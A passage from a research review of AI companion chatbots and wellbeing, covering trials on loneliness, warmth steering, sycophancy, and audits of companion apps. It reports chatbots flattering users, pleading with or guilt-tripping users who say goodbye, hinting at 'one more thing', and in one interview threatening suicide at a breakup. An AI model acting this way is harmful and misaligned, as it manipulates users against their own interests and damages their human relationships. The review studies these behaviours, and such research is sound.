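This trap doesn't require weak self-control. *Product market traps in social media*, a later brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports why people kept using an app they wished would disappear. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The researchers found no trap for map apps, which have no social side, as only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without map apps.

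An agreement to quit together might not last. Even after the researchers had asked the other students to leave, the average user wanted more than $35 to leave too, so each would be tempted to return.

The group deactivation never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at 45% on average, so they did not see it as purely hypothetical, but only about half of the users were willing to join a deactivation study at all. When the researchers asked students directly, 57% of Instagram users and 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, but willingness to pay ranked the two apps in the opposite order. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, though by both measures many users would rather the app were gone.

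In the deactivation trials, people who left Facebook or Instagram while their friends stayed felt slightly better on average. They should have felt worse if being the only one absent is as bad as students fear. Students may expect missing out to be worse than it is, and Bursztyn and colleagues accept that misperceptions could contribute. Alternatively, three questions about mood may not capture the harm of missing a party. If the fear is justified, though, trials in which people quit alone underestimate the benefit of a whole school quitting together.

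### Whether companions create the same trap

A companion chatbot could cause overuse just as a feed can, because neither habit nor problems with self-control depend on other users. Researchers could repeat the *Digital Addiction* experiment with companions by paying some users to chat less and offering others time limits, but the results would be harder to interpret. Someone might stay away after the payments stopped because the habit had weakened, or because they had got over the loss of a relationship. Someone might also turn down limits because their preferences had shifted and they no longer wanted to chat less.

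The network trap applies less readily to AI companions. A private conversation with a chatbot is much the same whether ten people or ten million use the app, and people who don't use it don't miss out on gossip or invitations. In this respect a companion is more like a map app than like TikTok. Allcott and colleagues suggest in their 2026 brief that AI-generated content may weaken network effects even on social media, because such content doesn't depend on other people posting.

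A weaker version of the trap could still arise. If a teenager's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, they have less time for the teenager, who may then want one too. This would require very widespread use. Companies can also place companions inside existing social networks. Someone who stays on Instagram because of their friends will keep coming across Meta's AI characters there.

Even a single user can end up in a similar position through attachment, if they wish they had never started using a companion but stay because leaving would distress them. The sum they would demand to give it up then overstates its benefit, as with TikTok. Researchers could check for this by asking users how much they would need to be paid to quit and whether they would rather never have started.

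If AI companions mainly cause self-control problems, people can act on their own. Wait Until 8th is an American campaign in which parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. Each pledge takes effect only once ten families with children in the same school grade have signed, so that no child is the only one without a phone. Parents worried about a companion app have less need to wait for other families to join them.

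## Randomised trials of companion chatbots

In most chatbot experiments, researchers ask people to start using a product, whereas in the social media trials they asked people to stop. Many chatbot experiments have every participant talk to some kind of chatbot, so they compare different designs rather than chatbot use with non-use.

### Relief after one conversation

The simplest trials measure loneliness just before and after a single chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. The companion was "Jessie", a chatbot the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-3 and instructed to be creative and very talkative. The table gives average loneliness on a 100-point scale.

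| How people spent 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to the same chatbot, believing it was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, while the change after YouTube could be due to chance. The groups had only 32 to 58 people each because the researchers excluded about half of the recruits for failing a comprehension check. The results were similar when these recruits were included.

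A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, compared three chatbots built on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a caring companion and by 2.1 points after one with a formal assistant. It did not fall after a chat with a bot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, and this explained more of its advantage than its perceived competence did.

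Asking people about loneliness before a chat might hint at what the researchers hope to find, so in another experiment De Freitas and colleagues asked only afterwards. Loneliness scores were 25.6 in the companion group and 36.9 in the group with the limited bot, so the hint can't account for the whole effect.

### From minutes to weeks

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial in which 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day to a companion that could remember earlier conversations, while 362 people only answered questions about their loneliness. Average loneliness scores fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it.

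But the group without a companion also became less lonely, scoring 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth. The companion group's average before each chat was in the same range. The difference between the groups therefore came from measuring the companion group straight after a chat. The trial shows that a companion can relieve loneliness every day for a week, but not that it leaves people less lonely between chats.

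To test for a lasting benefit, Li, Folk and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2026). According to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), an account from the researchers' university, the University of British Columbia, one group texted another first-year student they didn't know. Another group texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The third group wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

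Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the 9% drop was statistically significant. Students did report less negative mood just after talking to the chatbot Sam than after writing in the journal.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, which suggests that the difference did not come from receiving support. Students showed more empathy towards a person than towards Sam, and Li thinks that people may need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people. Petrova (2026) reported in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end, while very few of the others kept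 talking to Sam.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the human partners had briefly met in person before they started texting. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start, and a new university offers many chances to meet people. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggested that companion chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

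The evidence on older people is too limited to show whether chatbots reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials of chatbots or robots, with 190 participants. The average effect was a 0.67 SD reduction in loneliness, but the margin of error ran from a 2.57 SD reduction to a 1.23 SD increase, so the trials are compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm.

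Writing one sentence in a journal takes less time and effort than a conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used a more closely matched control activity. For 21 days, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. Both had game-like interfaces, rewards for taking part and advertisements for subscriptions, so the trial compared two products designed to hold attention. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health, but with 183 participants the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

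### Voice, topic and time spent

Other trials ask which kind of chatbot is better or worse for people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers asked them to talk to it for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

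- text only
- a neutral voice with a professional manner
- an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive

They also randomly assigned what people talked about. One group chose their own topics, another got a personal question each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the third got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. Combining the three versions with the three kinds of topic made nine groups.

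People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot most, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Differences in loneliness and emotional dependence were very small. Among people who spent the same amount of time, voice users ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 points less dependent on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal questions ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

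Comparing people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot also weakens the randomisation. Voice led people to talk for longer, so someone who typed for six minutes a day was unusually keen for a text user, while someone who spoke for six minutes was typical of voice users. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice would seem to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later events. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might both talk more and feel worse. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly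 assign some people to talk for longer.

In the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, by contrast, people who sent more messages felt slightly more relief from loneliness after each chat. Both patterns could occur if lonelier people talk more and also have more loneliness to relieve.

Across all nine groups of the four-week trial, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. No group went without a chatbot, so these changes might have had other causes, such as holidays or the season.

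### Adjusting how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the paper on socioaffective alignment, and a team from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute varied a chatbot's warmth more precisely. As they describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they changed the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers found a list of numbers, v, that they could add to the activations at one layer:

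new activations = original activations + λ × v

They found v by collecting pairs of replies to the same message. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, for example using humour, showing signs of emotion or claiming personal experiences, and the other was formal and distant. They adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The number λ sets the strength and direction of the effect. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 its replies are strongly relationship-seeking, and at −1 they are relationship-avoiding.

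Users can't talk a steered chatbot out of its assigned manner as easily as one that relies on written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered versions shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial involved 2,028 British adults, who talked to a steered version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five steering levels (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), either emotional or political topics, and a chatbot with or without memory of past conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

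More warmth was better only up to a point. The curve that the researchers fitted to people's ratings has the form

rating = a + bλ − cλ² − dλ³

where b, c and d are positive. Ratings rise as the chatbot goes from cold to moderately warm, and then fall as the last two terms grow. Enjoyment peaked at a dose of about 0.5, and so did attachment and the wish for AI companionship in future. At the full dose, people seemed to find the chatbot off-putting.

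A company that kept making its chatbot warmer for as long as users liked the change would therefore stop before the extreme, but at about the dose that creates the most attachment. Commercial models may already be close to that dose. The researchers tested 100 models and estimated that the typical 2025 release was as warm as their chatbot at a dose of 0.28, and that models were getting warmer each year.

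Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although users clearly noticed it. This is evidence against the idea that memory is what makes people attached to a companion, at least over a month of short, scheduled chats.

### Wanting without liking

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while liking it less.

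In the first session of the steering trial, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the chatbots. Each week, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations had ended. This rating averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster with them. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell over the same period, and faster with the warm versions. At the end, users of the warm versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. A single session had no such effect a month later. This is experimental evidence of a preference shift,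 although it is based on stated intentions rather than behaviour.

The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Random variation in two unrelated ratings would put about a quarter of people in that category, so the figure alone is weak evidence of an effect. The comparison between chatbot versions is more informative. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics and the cold one politics.

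The result resembles the two-self model of feeds, because in both cases continued use makes a product seem more beneficial to someone than it is. Growing sadness at parting could also keep someone returning to a companion that no longer benefits them.

The match is loose, however, partly because liking is a feeling, whereas a reflective preference is a considered judgement. The trial's closest measure of such a judgement was the helpfulness rating, which didn't decline. The warm versions were also still slightly more engaging than the cold ones after four weeks, so people had not come to dislike them. Sadness rose most sharply in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and some of that rise may have been ordinary regret that something pleasant was ending. The researchers also set the number of sessions, so participants who wanted the chatbot more could not show it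 by using it more.

Warmth improved people's mood after each conversation, though this effect shrank as the weeks passed. It did not improve their wellbeing over the month. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health and 0.04 SD for social health, a measure that combines loneliness and connection to others. The margins of error rule out effects much larger than 0.1 SD in either direction.

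People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. In a non-randomised comparison, they did no worse than people who had only one session, so the researchers suspect a missed benefit more than direct harm.

### Flattery and the people it leaves out

Stronger steering towards warmth also made the chatbot more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate their effects. Other experiments have varied sycophancy while keeping the tone the same and looked at how it affects users' relationships with other people.

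*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first tested 11 leading models on Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models said the writer was not at fault. Two experiments then tested how such replies affect people.

In one trial, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. Afterwards, they rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other half did, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the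 conflict less often, which may partly explain the results.

The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of these people may have been right not to apologise. The other experiment avoids this problem, because its 804 participants imagined themselves in disputes where human readers had found them at fault. The effects were larger, as participants' sense of being right rose by 2.04 points and their willingness to make amends fell by 1.45 points. But it may be easier to change someone's mind about an imaginary quarrel than a real one. Neither experiment checked whether people later apologised.

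Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) extended this work to three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because uncritical support might be harmful in such cases.

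By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one. They scored 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family as a source of advice. But they spent as much time with other people, and their mood was no different.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. The sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for much of the fall in satisfaction. In a separate experiment, a single sycophantic conversation led people to expect that making someone close to them understand would take more effort. Social satisfaction was not one of the trial's main outcomes, so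 the result needs repeating. The effects were no stronger among people with few social ties, which suggests they are not confined to a vulnerable minority.

Letting people choose a style may not help. Another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Training on such choices would favour flattery, as it did with the simulated users.

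### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same method as the Facebook studies. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

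Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the one-day group. Participants also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their emotional state, broader wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the roughly 70% of participants who answered the follow-up survey.

These people were not using ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI replaces small requests for help that used to bring people together, such as asking a relative for a recipe. About 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks said they had turned to other people in this way. If this explanation is right, a chatbot can reduce human contact even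 if it isn't designed to form relationships or prolong conversations.

The result is less certain than the loneliness figures may suggest. In the two-week group, 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and the statistical adjustment for dropouts may not remove all the resulting bias. People also knew how long they had gone without AI, and those who expected to become more sociable may have tried to. People with older accounts benefited more, but people who used ChatGPT for longer each day did not.

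### How the results fit together

Across the trials, a supportive chatbot usually made people feel better straight after a conversation. Changing a chatbot's style, or giving up AI altogether, consistently had little effect on general wellbeing within two to four weeks. There were clearer effects on how willing people were to apologise, how satisfying they found their friends, and how often they saw them.

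Much of the apparent conflict between results on loneliness comes from differences in when researchers measured it and what they compared. A chatbot matched a human stranger over 15 minutes but did worse over two weeks, perhaps because two students can become friends in that time. In one trial, giving up AI increased contact with other people, while in another, a sycophantic chatbot left it unchanged. Both findings could be true, because the first trial compared AI with no AI and the second compared two kinds of chatbot.

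None of these trials tested whether a chatbot trained for engagement affects wellbeing differently over several months from one that was not. The researchers made their chatbots warm or sycophantic through instructions or steering, which may not produce the same traits as a company's training. Most participants did not already use companion chatbots. In most of the trials, the researchers also decided how often people should talk to the chatbot, even though this is the main thing engagement optimisation tries to change.

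Running the missing trial would be difficult for a university but not for a company. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, about the size of the benefit from leaving Facebook, would take roughly 12,500 people. Chai's thirty-day tests of its reward models had at least 10,000 new users in each group. A company that ran such a test for longer could measure wellbeing as well as retention mainly by adding a short survey at the beginning and the end.

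## Audits of how companion apps keep users talking

Researchers built or altered most of the chatbots in those trials, whereas an audit examines the apps people download. An audit can show how often an app's characters plead with users to stay, but not whether training for engagement causes this. The developer may instead have written the plea into the chatbot's instructions, or the chatbot may have learned it from novels.

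### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, although they could just close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched real conversations for 60 farewell phrases. At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early general chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to announce that they have decided to stop, a signal that a feed seldom gets before the user closes the app.

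To see how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps, and two of them checked the 1,200 replies for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support wellbeing.

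The average for the five apps other than Flourish is 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives 43%, but the counts in the results support the lower figure. The abstract also describes the farewells as real, although the users were simulated.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a farewell when told to, and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

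| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
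| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

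All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. Hinting at "one more thing" worked best, and people who received the hint sent about 15 times as many messages as those who got a neutral reply. The effect was smaller than that ratio suggests, because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral reply. The hint extended conversations by less than a minute and a half. Participants had also been told to say goodbye, so some may have been in less of a hurry than a user with a real reason to leave.

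### Why people stayed

People's ratings of how they had felt suggest that anger contributed to the effect of all five tactics, and curiosity to the effect of the hint. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger made people write more but did not keep them much longer, which fits a brief retort before leaving. Guilt explained none of the effect, though it might matter more to someone who has known a companion for a year.

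De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough", while another called it a weirdo. A system that counts messages would record both replies as engagement. X's formula similarly counts a hostile reply the same as a friendly one.

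In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect doesn't depend on an established relationship. The hint made people more curious but did not change their enjoyment.

Companies have some reason to avoid the cruder tactics of restraint, neglect and pressure, which all made readers more inclined to leave the app. The hint and the complaint about leaving too soon did not have this effect, and together they accounted for up to half of the manipulative replies in the audit. A company that dropped only the tactics that made users more likely to leave might therefore keep the most effective one, if people behave as they predicted after reading one exchange. That tactic may weaken as users become familiar with it. A summary of a talk by De Freitas, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), reports that curiosity holds people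 less when they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

### Five apps from sign-up to cancellation

Much of what keeps people in an app lies outside the conversation. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the five most-used Android apps that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character. One researcher followed a script on each app, first creating an account, then trying the free features, and finally paying for a subscription and cancelling it. Two researchers independently annotated each app's recordings from the last two stages, then compared notes.

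They counted a design as a dark pattern if it manipulated information or choices to benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whether or not anyone intended it. They gave human-like design its own category.

| App | Dark patterns: information | Dark patterns: choices | Dark patterns: other | Human-like design | Relationship levels and daily rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 | No |
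| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 | No |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 | Yes |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 | Yes |
| **Total** | **87** | **100** | **89** | **171** | |

Many of the 276 dark patterns are sales tactics that any app might use. More than half of the patterns involving choices displayed the options unequally, such as a large "subscribe" button with a tiny X to decline. The totals also depend on how many screens an app has, so they are a poor way to rank the five apps. Annotators disagreed about 12% of the "other" patterns, often over whether a common advertising practice was bad enough to count as a dark pattern.

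The levelling systems are more specific to companion apps. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign a level to the user's "relationship" with a character. Certain actions raise the level, which unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". All three also give users virtual currency for opening the app each day. Linky puts this reward on the subscription screen, so users who collect it also see the prices.

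Over a third of the notes on human-like design concerned inner states, such as emotions or hunger. Another quarter concerned physical actions, as when a character suggested going out for coffee. Replika's characters keep a "diary" of what they supposedly did while the user was away. When the researchers said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go, and those on Linky and Replika asked why. HiWaifu's character walked away, and Paradot sent a portrait with a blank expression. The researchers sent each app only one such message, so they couldn't tell how often it would reply this way.

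In the Google Play reviews that Rauh and colleagues sampled, users praised human-like characters more often than they complained about them. The audit covered only the first days of use, in November 2025, before anyone had time to become attached.

### Sixteen romantic relationships

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared extracts from their chats. Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, getting them to act for the product's benefit instead of their own. An example that predates chatbots is a dialogue box worded to make users feel they are letting someone down by declining an offer.

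The companions tended to escalate the relationship, ask for reassurance and push past limits that users had set. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant's AI boyfriend would "block" her after an argument. Winning him back used up her free messages quickly, and then she had to pay for more. Another companion threatened suicide when a woman wanted to break up.

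Similar behaviour pleased some participants and bothered others. Some participants chose an app for its explicit images, while others complained that their companions turned every subject into sex. One man's companion falsely claimed to share his experience of being autistic in an unsympathetic family, but he felt that it helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

The study can't show how common these behaviours are, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which extracts to share. The behaviour may also have been less deliberate than the word "design" implies. Six of the 16 participants had relationships with general assistants, and the companion that expressed worry about being abandoned was ChatGPT. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that a user had based on a mentally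 ill figure from a book.

### Benchmarks of companion behaviour

A benchmark makes models easier to compare than anecdotes do, because it gives them all the same test and scores their replies. To build the *INTIMA* benchmark, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) started from Reddit posts about ChatGPT as a companion and identified 31 themes, such as giving the chatbot a name or preferring it to people. They then used language models to write 368 test messages on these themes.

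Another model scores each reply for four traits that encourage attachment: agreeing uncritically, prolonging the conversation, presenting the AI as human-like, and presenting it as better than people. It also scores each reply for four traits that set limits: suggesting human company, recommending professional help, mentioning the limitations of software, and refusing a human role. The first four traits are partly based on DarkBench, a benchmark of dark patterns in language models generally.

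All four models in the original test encouraged attachment more than they set limits. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Their behaviour also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to refuse a human role when users expressed love or friendship, but it rarely set limits with users who were lonely, grieving or distressed. OpenAI's o3-mini set more limits with those users.

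*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scoring to longer conversations and some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash. Simulated users gradually confided in the chatbot, drew back, or did one and then the other. The researchers compared the chatbots' replies with those of human supporters in a collection of emotional-support chats. All eight models scored higher than the humans on prolonging the conversation and on uncritical agreement, whichever course the conversation took.

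The models also sometimes returned to a painful subject after the user had moved on. In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then turned to practical matters. Several messages later, when the user needed to find the instructions for a project, the model gave advice on what to do if searching caused another attack. Kwok and colleagues don't know whether users would find this attentive or unnecessary.

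That uncertainty affects all such scores. INTIMA, for example, counts follow-up questions as a way of prolonging the conversation, but a good friend asks them too. Other benchmarks try to measure whether a chatbot is a good companion. *CompanionBench* (2026) scores real support separately from warmth, and finds that models made for role-play rank near the bottom. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) rates the quality of conversations and of the relationship, but acknowledges that its measures do not cover dependence in long-term use. A model could therefore score well and still make people dependent.

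### The counterparts in feeds

Most of these tactics resemble something that social media and video apps already do.

| Companion app | Nearest counterpart in a feed | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A question at the end of every reply | Autoplay | Autoplay needs no response, while ignoring a question can feel rude |
| A hint of "one more thing" after a goodbye | A preview of the next video | The hint follows a stated wish to stop |
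| Relationship levels and daily rewards | Streaks, which count consecutive days of use | The user's progress represents closeness to a character |
| A message asking where the user is | A notification | The product itself claims to miss the user |
| A plea when the user cancels | A cancel button worded to cause guilt | The chatbot can argue with the user's reasons |

Autoplay starts the next item before people have considered whether to stop. When a companion app pleads with users who have said goodbye, they have already decided to leave, so the plea has to change their minds or make leaving awkward. That makes it easier to notice and resent than autoplay, and harder to excuse as a misreading of what the user wanted.

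Notifications from AI companions can be much more personal than those from recommender-driven apps. While one of Chen and Hiniker's participants was visiting the city where her boyfriend lived, her companion sent messages asking why she was with someone else and telling her that it "could be better". Linky sent Rauh and colleagues dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and it was often unclear whether a person or an AI character had written them. Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency for turning on notifications. Linky users who want to turn them off have to find at least four settings on two screens.

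### Imitation, scripting or optimisation

Somebody had to program the levels, rewards and notification settings, so those are deliberate. The origin of the manipulative replies is less clear, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open.

Companion characters plausibly learn to cling by imitation, since language models are trained on fiction and forum posts in which people protest when someone leaves. Users also write many of the characters, and a character described as jealous will tend to act jealously. Linky has a category for obsessive and sometimes violent lovers. All eight models in *Beyond Small Talk* prolonged conversations more than human supporters did. Imitating ordinary supportive people would not explain this, but imitating lovers in novels might, because lovers have more reason to cling than strangers who offer emotional support.

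A company could also instruct its characters to keep users talking. The absence of manipulation on Flourish shows that an app can avoid it, but not how, because Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose and business model, and probably in its instructions and training.

Training on user behaviour could produce the same replies even if no developer designed them. In the experiment, "one more thing" drew many more messages than a plain goodbye, so a reward model that predicts whether the user will write again should favour it. Talkie, whose developer MiniMax marks down replies without a "hook", had one of the highest rates of manipulation. But Chai, which also trains on user behaviour, had the lowest rate of the five apps that manipulated users. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye more often when its developers trained it to earn heart reactions from users. Optimisation may therefore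 teach a chatbot either to prolong a conversation or to let it end, depending on which user behaviour the developers reward.

A company could distinguish between these explanations by sending the same farewells to the same characters before and after the model's engagement training, then repeating the test without the company's instructions. Outside auditors can usually test only the finished app. The company's results would indicate whether to rewrite the characters, the instructions or the training target. They could also matter legally, since the EU's AI Act prohibits some "purposefully manipulative" techniques.

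## Usage records and surveys of heavy users

Surveys and usage logs, unlike audits and most trials, cover people who chose to use a chatbot, including the heaviest users. But those people may have differed from everyone else before they started using it, a problem social media researchers have argued about for more than a decade.

### Lessons from the social media dispute

Jonathan Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge argue that social media has contributed to a rise in depression among teenagers, and point out that heavy users report worse mental health than light users. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who are prominent sceptics, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. Haidt and Twenge objected that this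 combined boys with girls and included every kind of screen. For girls and social media alone, they put the strength of the correlation at 0.15 to 0.20, or about 2% to 4% of the variation.

Both sets of figures can be right, since they describe different groups and activities. Neither shows what causes what, because a teenager who is already unhappy may scroll more.

Many of these surveys also relied on people's estimates of their own use. A 2021 meta-analysis by Douglas Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.38 between such estimates and device records. Random errors make a real association look weaker, but if unhappy people overestimate their use more than others do, their errors can create a false one.

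Some of the best evidence of harm avoids these problems. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, and the economist Luca Braghieri and colleagues found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it reached their college. Experiments in which people left Facebook found effects of similar size. Research on companion chatbots still depends mostly on surveys.

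### Companionship on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories containing 4,664 sessions. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

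People do not always describe their use of a chatbot as companionship, so the researchers identified it in three ways. They asked people their main reason for using chatbots, had GPT-4o classify people's descriptions of their favourite character, and had language models summarise and classify the donated sessions. They measured wellbeing by averaging the answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

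| Sign of companionship | How common it was | Associated difference in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| The person chose it as their main reason | 11.8% of people | −0.48 |
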